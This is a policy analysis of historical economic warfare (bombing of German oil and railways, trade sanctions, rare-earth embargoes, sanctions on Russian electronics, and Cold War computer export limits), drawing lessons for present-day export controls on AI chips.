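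The Germans repaired the plants quickly. Bombers knocked out Leuna, the largest, on 12 May, and several thousand workers had it partly running about ten days later. The bombers returned on 28 May. By early July the plant was back at 75% of capacity, so they attacked again on 7 July, and then on 20 July, when it had reached 53%. Over a year of such attacks, Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity. Keeping it there took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times what the Allies dropped on the bearing industry in the whole war.

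Harrison writes that the Allies could have prevented recovery by bombing the oil plants repeatedly but did not do so. The record of Leuna is hard to reconcile with this, although American investigators concluded that the Allies should have attacked oil sooner and more often.

Part of the difference from Schweinfurt is effort, since bearing plants received about half of 1% of Allied bombs and oil targets, by Harrison's figures, received about 11%. Oil was also harder to replace. Speer pointed out that a damaged engineering works could restart bit by bit with whatever machine tools survived, whereas a chemical plant needed at least one complete chain of processes before it could make anything. Such a plant was also nearly impossible to break up and move, so the Allies always knew where to bomb again. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairing the industry, dispersing it and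 moving it underground, and had not finished when the war ended.

Germany also had no other source of oil to replace what the synthetic plants produced. It had built the plants before the war to replace imports it expected to lose in a blockade. Harrison notes that their output was already a costly substitute and was going to valuable uses. Romania's wells, the main alternative, fell to the Soviet army in August 1944.

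Slack still delayed the effects of the bombing. Stocks of fuel lasted about six months. Many of the same plants also made nitrogen, which goes into fertiliser and explosives, and the government protected explosives production by taking nitrogen away from farmers. Agriculture had received 54% of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. Officials first planned to give it 25% for the following year, then cut it off altogether. By the end of 1944 there was no more nitrogen to take from farmers, explosives production fell, and munitions factories began to bulk out shells with rock salt. As in Olson's account, the economy gave up its least valued uses first, until those uses ran out.

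The failure was also uneven across fuels. According to EUCMH's translation, Speer said that Germany kept making about 60,000 tons a month each of motor gasoline and diesel until the end of the war. Aviation fuel was the grade Germany needed most, but from September 1944 the air force received 30,000 tons a month and needed at least 160,000. Workers could restart basic production between raids, but they did not have time to repair the units that upgraded ordinary fuel for aircraft.

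### Railways and canals

Transport received an even larger share of the bombing, more than a quarter. Railways and waterways carried nearly all German freight, while commercial road haulage carried less than 3%. Harrison explains the effect by noting that substitution itself depends on transport. If one factory stops, others can fill the gap only if trains are running to carry their products. A single broken bridge did little harm because traffic could go round it, but in the autumn of 1944 the Allies broke so many connections at once that no way round remained.

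Earlier adaptation made this worse, because firms that had split their production among small sites to escape the bombers depended more heavily on the railways to bring the parts together. The Survey concluded that dispersal had given immediate relief but later added to Germany's difficulties. A target's response to one restriction can thus leave it more exposed to the next, and counting successful workarounds would not reveal this.

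The best evidence that bombing caused the collapse comes from a smaller British survey, which Harrison describes. Its staff compared 23 bombed railway districts with the eight that had not been bombed. From August 1944, traffic fell steeply in the bombed districts but not in the others. Arms production fell one or two months after rail traffic did. The evidence for this link between traffic and production is weaker, because it rests on ten monthly figures from a period when, as Harrison says, everything was collapsing at once.

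The British and the Americans disagreed about whether the attacks on oil or on transport had mattered more. The British survey attributed the final failure of fuel supplies mainly to the railways, which could no longer bring the oil plants what they needed or distribute the fuel in stock. Its lead author, Solly Zuckerman, had been responsible for the plan to bomb the railways of occupied France, so he had a stake in the answer. The Americans also considered the attacks on transport the decisive blow to the economy as a whole, while Speer thought the decisive attacks were those on chemical plants, among which he counted synthetic oil plants. The campaigns overlapped in time and each made the other more damaging, so the records probably cannot settle the matter.

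The planners underestimated how easily Germany could replace some things, but they overestimated how easily it could replace lost electricity. They never made electricity a priority target, partly because they believed that the German grid could easily switch power from one region to another. The American investigators found that it could not. Secret minutes of German planning meetings recorded fears that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the system was. The Survey estimated that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity. Nobody tested this, and Germany might have found ways to adapt to that too. The Survey judged that the American air forces' information on the German economy had been inadequate at the start of the war.

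### Complements to combat

Harrison (2020) found no case in either world war in which attacks on an economy replaced fighting, though advocates of blockade and bombing had often hoped they would. He describes economic warfare and combat as strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

In Germany, the bombing and the fighting depended on each other. The Allies could not bomb oil plants and railways at will until their fighters had beaten the German air force. The loss of fuel did its worst damage because German forces were fighting on several fronts and needed fuel immediately. When Germany launched its Ardennes offensive in December 1944, it had too little fuel to complete it and counted on capturing Allied stocks. Early in 1945, the Soviet army overran about 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline. A country at peace with the same fuel production could have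 parked its tanks and gone on rebuilding.

Germany's aircraft output was a poor measure of its fighting power in the air. After very heavy raids on every known aircraft factory in February 1944, the German air force accepted more planes in March than it had in January. It accepted 39,807 that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Judged by these figures alone, the raids would have seemed a complete failure, but the German air force never again seriously threatened Allied control of the air. It was losing experienced pilots faster than it could replace them, and the fuel shortage cut into the training of new ones. The Survey's staff acknowledged that they could not determine what had happened to many of the new planes.

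Harrison sees some value in the attacks on production, because they forced Germany to use resources on adapting, and this burden built up over time. The British investigators compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing, from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the level the comparison implied, but war production fell only 6% short, because the authorities shifted most of the loss to civilian industry. Air defence also took up German resources. Speer told his questioners that about 30% of the guns made in 1944 were anti-aircraft guns, and that more than half of the electrical industry's armaments capacity went into radar and signals equipment for air defence. Harrison counts this diversion as a real Allied success but thinks the Allies lost too much in achieving it, since their aircraft losses were about as large as Germany's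 and their planes were worth more.

For controls on AI chips, competition is the closest equivalent to combat. A Chinese developer that is short of computing power suffers most when its rivals are advancing quickly and its customers or government want results now. This relationship is looser than the one between fuel and tanks, but it suggests that controls do more when the country imposing them is also advancing quickly, and less when it relies on them to make up for its own lack of progress.

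### From bombs to export licences

Bombing removes capacity the target already has, while an export control withholds supplies the target hoped to buy. The Allies could therefore attack a substitute as soon as it appeared, as they did each time Leuna restarted. A government that controls exports can refuse to sell machines, parts and services to a new Chinese chip factory, but refusal has no effect once the factory no longer needs them. The closest equivalent to another raid is a revised rule, and the first major revision of the American chip controls took thirteen months, whereas the bombers returned to Leuna after sixteen days.

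German engineers repairing bomb damage were rebuilding a mature industry, often with the original machines, so their record doesn't show how long a country would take to learn to make advanced chips for the first time. German resilience is therefore limited evidence that a peacetime economy would adapt easily to an export rule, even though its buildings are intact and neutral countries are willing to trade with it. Aviation fuel may be a better comparison, because it was the most demanding product to make and the one Germany could not restore.

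According to the Survey, Germany also had spare economic capacity when the bombing began. Many factories worked a single shift, relatively few women had joined the industrial workforce, and civilian consumption had stayed high in the early years of the war. Harrison agrees with later historians who think the Survey's staff exaggerated this spare capacity. He thinks the economy was highly mobilised much earlier than the Allies believed, and that it adapted anyway by finding substitutes and reallocating resources. If he is right, a lack of obvious idle capacity in a target country is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it seems.

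The war ended while several shortages were still growing. By the end of 1944 synthetic rubber production had fallen to about a sixth of its peak, yet investigators found no sign that this had limited arms production or the army's movement before the surrender. They thought the loss of steel might have become decisive if the war had gone on. It is unknown whether Germany could have overcome these shortages with another two or three years to build, which is about the period over which chip controls have to work.

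## Trade sanctions: case histories and statistics

Governments have imposed trade sanctions far more often than they have bombed an enemy's industry, and most sanctions, like chip controls, leave the target's factories standing. Estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 4% of cases to about 40%. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the think tank CNAS, gives the higher figure as the academic consensus. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success, and the large studies mostly measure success by political concessions. A chip control can succeed without a concession if the target cannot do what it wanted the chips for.

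### A third of cases or a twentieth

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 174 sanctions cases from 1914 to 2000. They rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. South Africa's abandonment of apartheid scored 4 for the result and 3 for the sanctions' contribution, for a total of 12. Haiti's military ruler also lost power in the 1990s, and that result scored 4 too. But the case counts as a failure because the sanctions' contribution scored only 1, since they had led desperate migrants to flee to the United States.

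Some cases had several aims or phases, which brings the total to 204 observations:

| Aim | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
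| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape had already disputed the previous edition's claim of 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40, or 4% of all cases. He attributed 18 to military force, found no real concession in eight, reclassified six as ordinary trade disputes and called three indeterminate. Some of the original codings are hard to defend. India's blockade of Hyderabad in 1948 counted as a success, although Indian troops conquered the state in four days. So did the League of Nations' action against Greece in 1925, although the League had rejected sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

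Rhodesia is less clear. White rule ended there in 1979, fourteen years after sanctions began, and Pape credits the guerrillas, who became much stronger once they could operate from Mozambique. But a government short of money and imports is also worse at fighting guerrillas, and Pape set aside whether economic pressure makes force more effective. If Harrison is right that economic warfare and combat reinforce each other, sanctions contributed to the outcome in some of the 18 cases. Pape also rechecked only the successes, so his review could lower the number of successes but not raise it.

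Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the dataset's authors, replied in the same journal, and Pape defended his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition kept the scoring method and again counted about a third of cases as successes. Its wording shows how much the scoring depends on judgement. The chapter on method describes a 3 for the sanctions' contribution as "substantial", while the conclusions call the same score "modest". Both sides could probably agree that sanctions often help a little but seldom settle a major dispute by themselves.

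The dataset is also a weak guide to when sanctions work. Sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product in the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues count as successes, compared with 1.6% in the failures. They also find that sanctions succeed more often against friends than against enemies, and more often against democracies than against autocracies. But Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that most of the relationships behind their advice were not statistically significant. In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of several factors they still believe matter.

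China is an unusual target for sanctions. In the median case, the country or coalition imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times the size of the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Sanctions succeeded about as often in the few cases where the ratio was ten or less, but hardly any of those cases resemble a contest between the world's two largest economies.

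### Concessions and denial

Pape's definitions matter more for chip controls than his count does. He reserves the term "economic sanctions" for pressure meant to make a government change its behaviour. Economic warfare tries to weaken the target's economy and so its armed forces, and a strategic embargo withholds particular goods to prevent or delay military improvements. Pape leaves both out of his count because the target cannot end them by giving in. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War was meant both to weaken Germany and to make its government yield. Pape judges that it succeeded as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's defeat, but failed as a sanction, because hardship did not make the government yield.

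American chip controls are mainly a strategic embargo in this sense. The US did not impose them as leverage to change a Chinese policy, although it has since used parts of them in trade talks. The success rates of a third and a twentieth therefore don't estimate the controls' chance of success.

The group in the Hufbauer data closest to AI controls is the 29 attempts to weaken a target's military potential, but it includes cases from both world wars. Covert action or military force accompanied 78% of the successes in this group and 35% of the failures, so it is hard to tell what withholding goods achieved by itself. The score for a control that delays a weapon by five years would also depend on whether the coder took its aim to be delay or prevention.

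Two cases show that a target's concessions can be a poor guide to what sanctions deny it. In 1976 the US pressed Taiwan to give up reprocessing nuclear fuel, a step towards a bomb. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success, while Pape counts it as a failure because Taiwan promised to stop and then carried on. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein pretended to possess banned weapons, but Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions had helped to stop him rebuilding them. Those sanctions, however, were the most comprehensive since the Second World War. The ban on Iraqi oil took away most of the money for buying anything abroad, so Iraq, unlike China, could not pay more to get round the controls.

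### Effects that fade

Sanctions that work tend to work early. In the Hufbauer data for the years after 1945, 55% of successes came within two years, while 62% of failures lasted more than four, according to *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions* (Dizaji and van Bergeijk, 2012). This is partly because an episode ends when the target gives in, whereas governments are reluctant to lift sanctions that have failed. Easy cases also finish early, so the cases that remain are harder.

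Dizaji and van Bergeijk think there is also an economic cause. Suppose a country grows more grain than it eats and exports the rest to pay for machines. When trade stops, it has too much grain and too few machines. It then moves workers and capital from farming into making machines, which leaves it poorer than it was with trade but better off than when trade first stopped. Giving in also becomes less attractive over time, because the country would have to pay to reorganise its economy again.

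They tested this on Iran using about 46 years of annual data and a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on the past values of all of them. They represented a boycott as a sudden fall in oil and gas income per person. In their main model, income per person fell for five years, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the sixth. They measured the political outcome with a score for how democratic Iran's institutions were. The score rose significantly only in the first year, and by the seventh the estimated effect was negative. In the version they published a year later, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (2013), the political effect is significant for two years.

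The data in the main model end in 2006, before the oil boycott that prompted the study, so the model shows how Iran responded to earlier swings in oil income rather than to that boycott. The model also traces the effect of a single shock, after which oil income can recover. Some of the fading of the effect may therefore reflect returning income rather than adaptation to a lasting loss.

Chip controls probably take effect more slowly than oil boycotts. A country cut off from new AI chips keeps the ones it has, so its loss should start small, grow, and shrink only when domestic production catches up. An early assessment could therefore easily underestimate the effect of a chip control, and could overestimate that of an oil boycott.

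Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength rather than tighten them step by step, because delay gives the target time to find other suppliers and build alliances. The US has tightened its chip rules step by step, though often because officials had not foreseen how companies would respond.

### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts and electronics. At the start of the 2010s China produced 97% of the world's supply, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014). In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and traders reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within days, and shipments resumed about two months later.

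If China's aim was the captain's release, its rare earth embargo might count as a success, though Japan was under other Chinese pressure at the time and it is unclear whether the embargo decided the matter. It did little to deprive Japanese industry of rare earths. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode because it looked like a best case for sanctions, with one dominant seller and a dependent buyer. They traced how companies responded and found that adjustments throughout the market kept the cost to Japan low. They conclude that estimates of what sanctions cost are unreliable if they ignore the structure of the market involved.

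The Human Progress opinion article *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* describes some of these adjustments. China could not police thousands of small miners, and some of their output left through neighbouring countries. Oil refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts, and magnet makers redesigned their alloys to use less rare earth or moved to other technologies. Prices soared in 2011 and then fell back to their earlier level.

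China's wider export limits in that period may have helped its competitors. *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains* reports that foreign industries using rare earths responded to the 2010 restrictions with new technology, and that such responses can be strong enough to leave the restricted industries better off.

### Rare earths in 2025

China tried again on 4 April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Human Progress predicted that markets would again undermine China's leverage. Within about two months, Ford and Suzuki had halted some car production because they could not get parts. China used this leverage to loosen US export controls. That summer, the US lifted new restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China as part of a deal that also restored rare-earth supplies. After China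 announced much broader controls in October, the two governments agreed to a truce. For a year, China suspended the October controls and the US suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Fifteen years should have been long enough to open mines and refineries elsewhere. The main obstacle was low prices. The first round of adaptation had pushed them down so far that new producers outside China could not cover their costs. Molycorp, which had revived the only large American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The mine's next owner sent most of its output to China for processing until 2025.

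It was also mostly users who had adapted, by learning to make each product with less rare earth. Few companies outside China learned to refine the metals or make magnets as cheaply as Chinese companies did. Demand then grew with electric cars and wind turbines. Meanwhile, China adapted too. It merged its producers into a few state-controlled groups and suppressed much of the illegal mining that had weakened the first embargo, and its 2025 licences concentrated on the heavier rare earths, which had the fewest other sources.

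Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths by paying for a substitute. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer, and eased the repayment terms when prices collapsed. Lynas survived, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. But Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, one of the heavy rare earths needed for magnets, until 2025. In July 2025 the US government took a similar approach, guaranteeing the American mine's owner a minimum price for ten years at nearly twice the market price at the time.

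Human Progress sees reason for calm because American defence uses less than 0.1% of the world's rare earths. By Olson's reasoning, a country could protect a use that small by giving up less valuable ones. But idle car factories were enough to win China concessions, so it did not need to stop American arms production. A chokepoint can thus be useful for bargaining without denying the target any military capability.

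### Electronics for Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US and its allies restricted exports of electronics needed for Russian weapons. They later agreed on a list of 50 product categories to watch most closely, many of them chips and components that are also common in household and industrial equipment.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (January 2024), by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute and an international group of sanctions experts, estimates from trade records that Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of "battlefield goods" from January to October 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Imports of a broader group of critical components fell by nearly 30%. Many of the goods had been rerouted through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Nathaniel Sher, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in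 May 2024, put China's share of Russia's imports of the priority goods at about 90% in 2023, up from about a third in 2021.

These figures measure value rather than quantity, and Russia was paying higher prices. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies calculated that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9%. The two studies cover different goods and periods, so we can't combine them exactly, but a 10% fall in value at prices 87% higher would mean a 52% fall in quantity. Trade records also miss goods that smugglers mislabel, which would make the true fall smaller.

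Even a large fall need not stop weapons production. Western and Ukrainian officials believed that by late 2023 Russia was making more missiles than before the invasion. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 worth of restricted electronics. An 87% rise in the price of the electronics adds less than 1% to the cost of the missile. If restricted chips make up 60% of the cost of an AI data centre, the same rise increases the total cost by 52%, and a fixed budget buys about a third less computing power. A control that only raises prices therefore hampers large AI projects much more than missile production.

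Enforcement improved when the US turned from the traders to their banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. According to Sher, China's exports of the priority goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million in December 2023 to a little over $300 million a month, though the December figure was unusually high. Hufbauer and colleagues had explained this kind of effect years earlier by arguing that scarcity raises the profit from smuggling and a trader can demand payment up front, whereas a bank earns its return over time, so it has more to lose and tends to avoid the risk.

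### Suppliers, quantities and who pays

AI chips have fewer suppliers than the chips Russia uses in missiles, and a large data centre needs a much larger share of world output. Dozens of companies make the ordinary chips that go into missiles, and resellers worldwide stock them. Factories make about a trillion semiconductor devices a year. If Russia fired 2,000 missiles a year with 100 restricted chips in each, it would need 200,000 chips, or one in every five million. A data centre with 100,000 leading AI chips needs about 1% of the world's annual output of such chips, which come from a handful of designers, most of which use the same Taiwanese manufacturer. A shipment of that size is much harder to hide. A military project that needs only a few hundred AI chips is closer to the Russian case.

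AI chips look more like rare earths in terms of suppliers. But rare earths also support Dallas's warning about market share, because users may find ways to use less before any new producer appears. Whether new producers survive depends on what happens when the restriction ends. In 2010 China briefly withheld rare earths and then sold them cheaply again, which gave other countries a warning but left new mines without customers.

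A lasting export ban encourages substitutes by reserving the market for them. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) makes this argument about Chinese chips. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 with roughly $20 billion and added $32 billion in 2019, but the early results were poor, partly because Chinese technology companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. American controls took that choice away and gave struggling Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won on their own. The article relies heavily on interviews with people in the industry, some of whom lose sales because of the controls, and demand alone does not enable a company to make advanced chips. But the article identifies a real drawback of bans, which is that they direct revenue to the companies developing substitutes.

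Selling the chips again would not necessarily undo this. Cheap Chinese rare earths drove out Molycorp because nobody was willing to cover its losses, but Lynas had Japanese backers who were willing to cover theirs. The Chinese state had been paying for a domestic chip industry for years before the controls began, so it may well keep its chipmakers going, as Lynas's backers did, even if Nvidia's chips become freely available.

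## Export limits on computers before AI

For nearly half a century before the AI chip rules, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to rival states. From the 1980s, they used a speed threshold to decide which ones to restrict. It is the closest precedent for today's chip thresholds. Officials raised it almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 as ordinary computers reached it.

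### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949 the US and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members came to include most NATO countries and Japan. They met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, including computers, but no treaty bound them and each government enforced the lists itself. CoCom disbanded in 1994.

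Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed official approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Approval depended partly on politics, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the US Commerce Department. The Ford administration let one company sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industry, while the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled similar sales over human rights and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

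The Soviet Union tried to fill the gap by copying and smuggling. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s, by which time IBM was selling the next generation. Copying saved design work and let Soviet users run Western software, but it kept them a generation behind.

Smugglers benefited from CoCom's poor tracking of goods after they left the factory. Only the US controlled re-exports, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s, using paperwork that falsely described them as permitted goods. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Still, Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a hostile state secretly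 obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a supercomputer. Galeev and Sastry include the VAX machines in a 1983 smuggling case, which their maker sold as minicomputers.

Soviet agencies also wasted some of what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Olson's reasoning depends on scarce supplies going to their most valuable uses, which the Soviet system often failed to ensure.

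The fastest Soviet computers were about a decade behind American ones. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the fastest machine that Soviet industry produced in series, peaked at 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 million. How much of this lag CoCom caused is less clear. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain ran the Defense Department's export controls, so he had reason to judge them favorably. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military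 development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to develop civilian technology or spread what it acquired.

### From 195 to 190,000

In January 1985 the US stopped requiring licences for ordinary personal computers, because manufacturers around the world were making millions of them. It kept its controls on supercomputers. Japanese companies had begun to make those too, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments had agreed to coordinate their exports, at first through a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

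Officials calculated MTOPS from a machine's hardware specifications without running a program on it. They multiplied the rate of each kind of operation by a factor for its word length in bits:

factor = 1/3 + word length / 96

A 64-bit operation counted as one and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Like TPP, the measure was easy to calculate from a data sheet, and it barely reflected how quickly data moved around the machine.

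The first two values in the table defined a supercomputer, which buyers in many countries could have only under safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance. The values from 1996 onward are the speeds above which a company needed a licence to sell to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Where there are two values, the lower one applied to military buyers. The US government published the first two values in the Federal Register, its official gazette. The values for 1996 and August 2000 are in *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The White House announced the other MTOPS values.

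| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 or 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 or 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 or 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New measure: 0.75 weighted teraflops |

On average the limit doubled about every thirteen months, but the early increases were far apart. The limit of 195 lasted two years and eight months. In February 1993, an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics complained to President Clinton that her company's products already exceeded it. The civilian limit of 7,000 lasted three and a half years, and then two presidents raised it five times in two and a half years.

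Goodman and colleagues say that the government tended to delay reviews until industry pressure built up. Japan also had to agree to changes. In September 1993 a US government report proposed a limit of 2,000, but negotiators settled on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. From 1998 the president also had to justify each increase to Congress.

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new measure counted only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, and gave the specialised vector processors used in traditional supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary processors. By then the old scale no longer distinguished unusual machines from ordinary ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*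 that most new desktop computers in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

### Two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over the limit with a test. They argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises: that some important military problems require powerful computers, that hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and that governments can control the computers. If these hold, there should be a range of workable limits between two bounds. With *U* for the speed of the most powerful machine that governments cannot control, and *A* for the speed of the least powerful machine that a dangerous application needs, the condition is

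*U* < *A*

and the limit belongs between the two. A limit below *U* burdens sellers without stopping buyers, while one above *A* lets the application through. If the target country can build something faster than any uncontrollable import, its own best machine sets *U*.

To find *U*, Goodman and colleagues looked at how easily a machine could escape control. Small machines sold in large numbers through dealers are hard to track, as are second-hand ones. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The Silicon Graphics Challenge series set the bound in 1995 because buyers could add processors without the maker's help. A customer could therefore buy a small machine below the limit and upgrade it later. In 1994 a related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines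 became uncontrollable about two years after launch, but conceded that one year might be more realistic for some models.

To find *A*, the team asked people who ran military programs how small a computer could do the job. The question was unusual for engineers, who always wanted a bigger machine, and the answers were partly subjective. The team had about three months and could interview only a few of the people responsible for some 700 applications. The answers were also based on American practice, so they may have overstated the needs of Russian or Chinese scientists who had learned to manage with less hardware.

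For mid-1995, the study put *U* at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. Above that, it found one group of applications starting at about 7,000, including processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors. Another group, between 10,000 and 15,000, included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test at the time. But the study expected *U* to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, overtaking the first group, and to pass 16,000 before 2000, overtaking the second.

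The limits of January 1996 drew on this study, but the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was already well below *U*. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was defensible when it took effect. By the study's forecast, it became obsolete about a year later, but it stayed in force until July 1999. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, acknowledged that machines above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available, as forecast in the study.

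A limit can also pass the test and remain "viable" while protecting less and less, because once *U* overtakes an application, that application no longer counts and the next most demanding one sets *A*. Most of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the controls could no longer restrict them. The same was true of the basic tasks in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was "no longer controllable".

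The two bounds tend to meet for any fixed task, because faster mass-market machines raise *U* while better algorithms lower the computing power the task needs. Only new and more demanding applications can keep a gap open. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They judged controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past", but had trouble finding important applications that clearly satisfied all three premises.

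### Linking small machines

The 1995 study estimated *U* mainly from single machines. It recognized that people could connect ordinary workstations into a cluster and divide a problem among them, and that nobody could control the parts. But the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and poorly on weather prediction, where the pieces must constantly exchange data. Few of the study's examples ran much faster with more than about a dozen workstations.

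India had already built a supercomputer, the Param, by linking chips that anyone could buy. In 1986 it had installed a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers disliked the price and the conditions, so they built their own machine. The 1992 Param had 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second, or very roughly 1,500 MTOPS, more than seven times the limit at the time. Its buyers included customers in Canada, Germany and Russia.

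By 2000, clusters of easily available computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. GAO concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it applied to each machine separately and could not stop a buyer from linking many small ones. Networking added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so the limit was equal to the combined ratings of only seven to nine of them.

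Clusters still performed worse than their ratings implied. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best comparable supercomputers. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. A Defense Department official thought some military problems still needed traditional supercomputers. The industry sold about 300 of these a year. Clustering therefore weakened the case for a general speed limit more than the case for controlling a small class of specialised machines.

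GAO reviewed possible changes to the limits, and each had a serious weakness. Controls on networking equipment would have failed because many countries made it, and much of the clustering software was free on the internet. Basing licences on the largest configuration a buyer could assemble inside one machine would have addressed upgrades but not clusters. Raising the limit to match clusters would have made it reflect the computing power buyers could already assemble, but would not have restored control.

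Another proposal was to make the limit rise automatically by tying it to a published list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested some form of indexing. An index would have spared officials the repeated negotiations. It would have suited the aim of keeping rivals a certain distance behind, but not the aim of keeping a particular dangerous task out of their reach.

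The government did not adopt GAO's main recommendation, a panel of experts to examine the alternatives. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but when GAO asked for evidence of a systematic study, they gave none. In March 2001, after the limit had risen to 85,000, GAO repeated its criticism in testimony to the Senate.

### Always late, or useful for a time

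In *H200*, Lewis counts the MTOPS limits among several American export-control failures. He argues that buyers could combine lesser chips, that constant progress made each limit obsolete, and that the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The history of the limits supports his second point. By 2000 the White House was setting the limit by forecasting the market. It chose 28,000 MTOPS because it expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be common within months, so the limit mainly kept ordinary sales free of paperwork.

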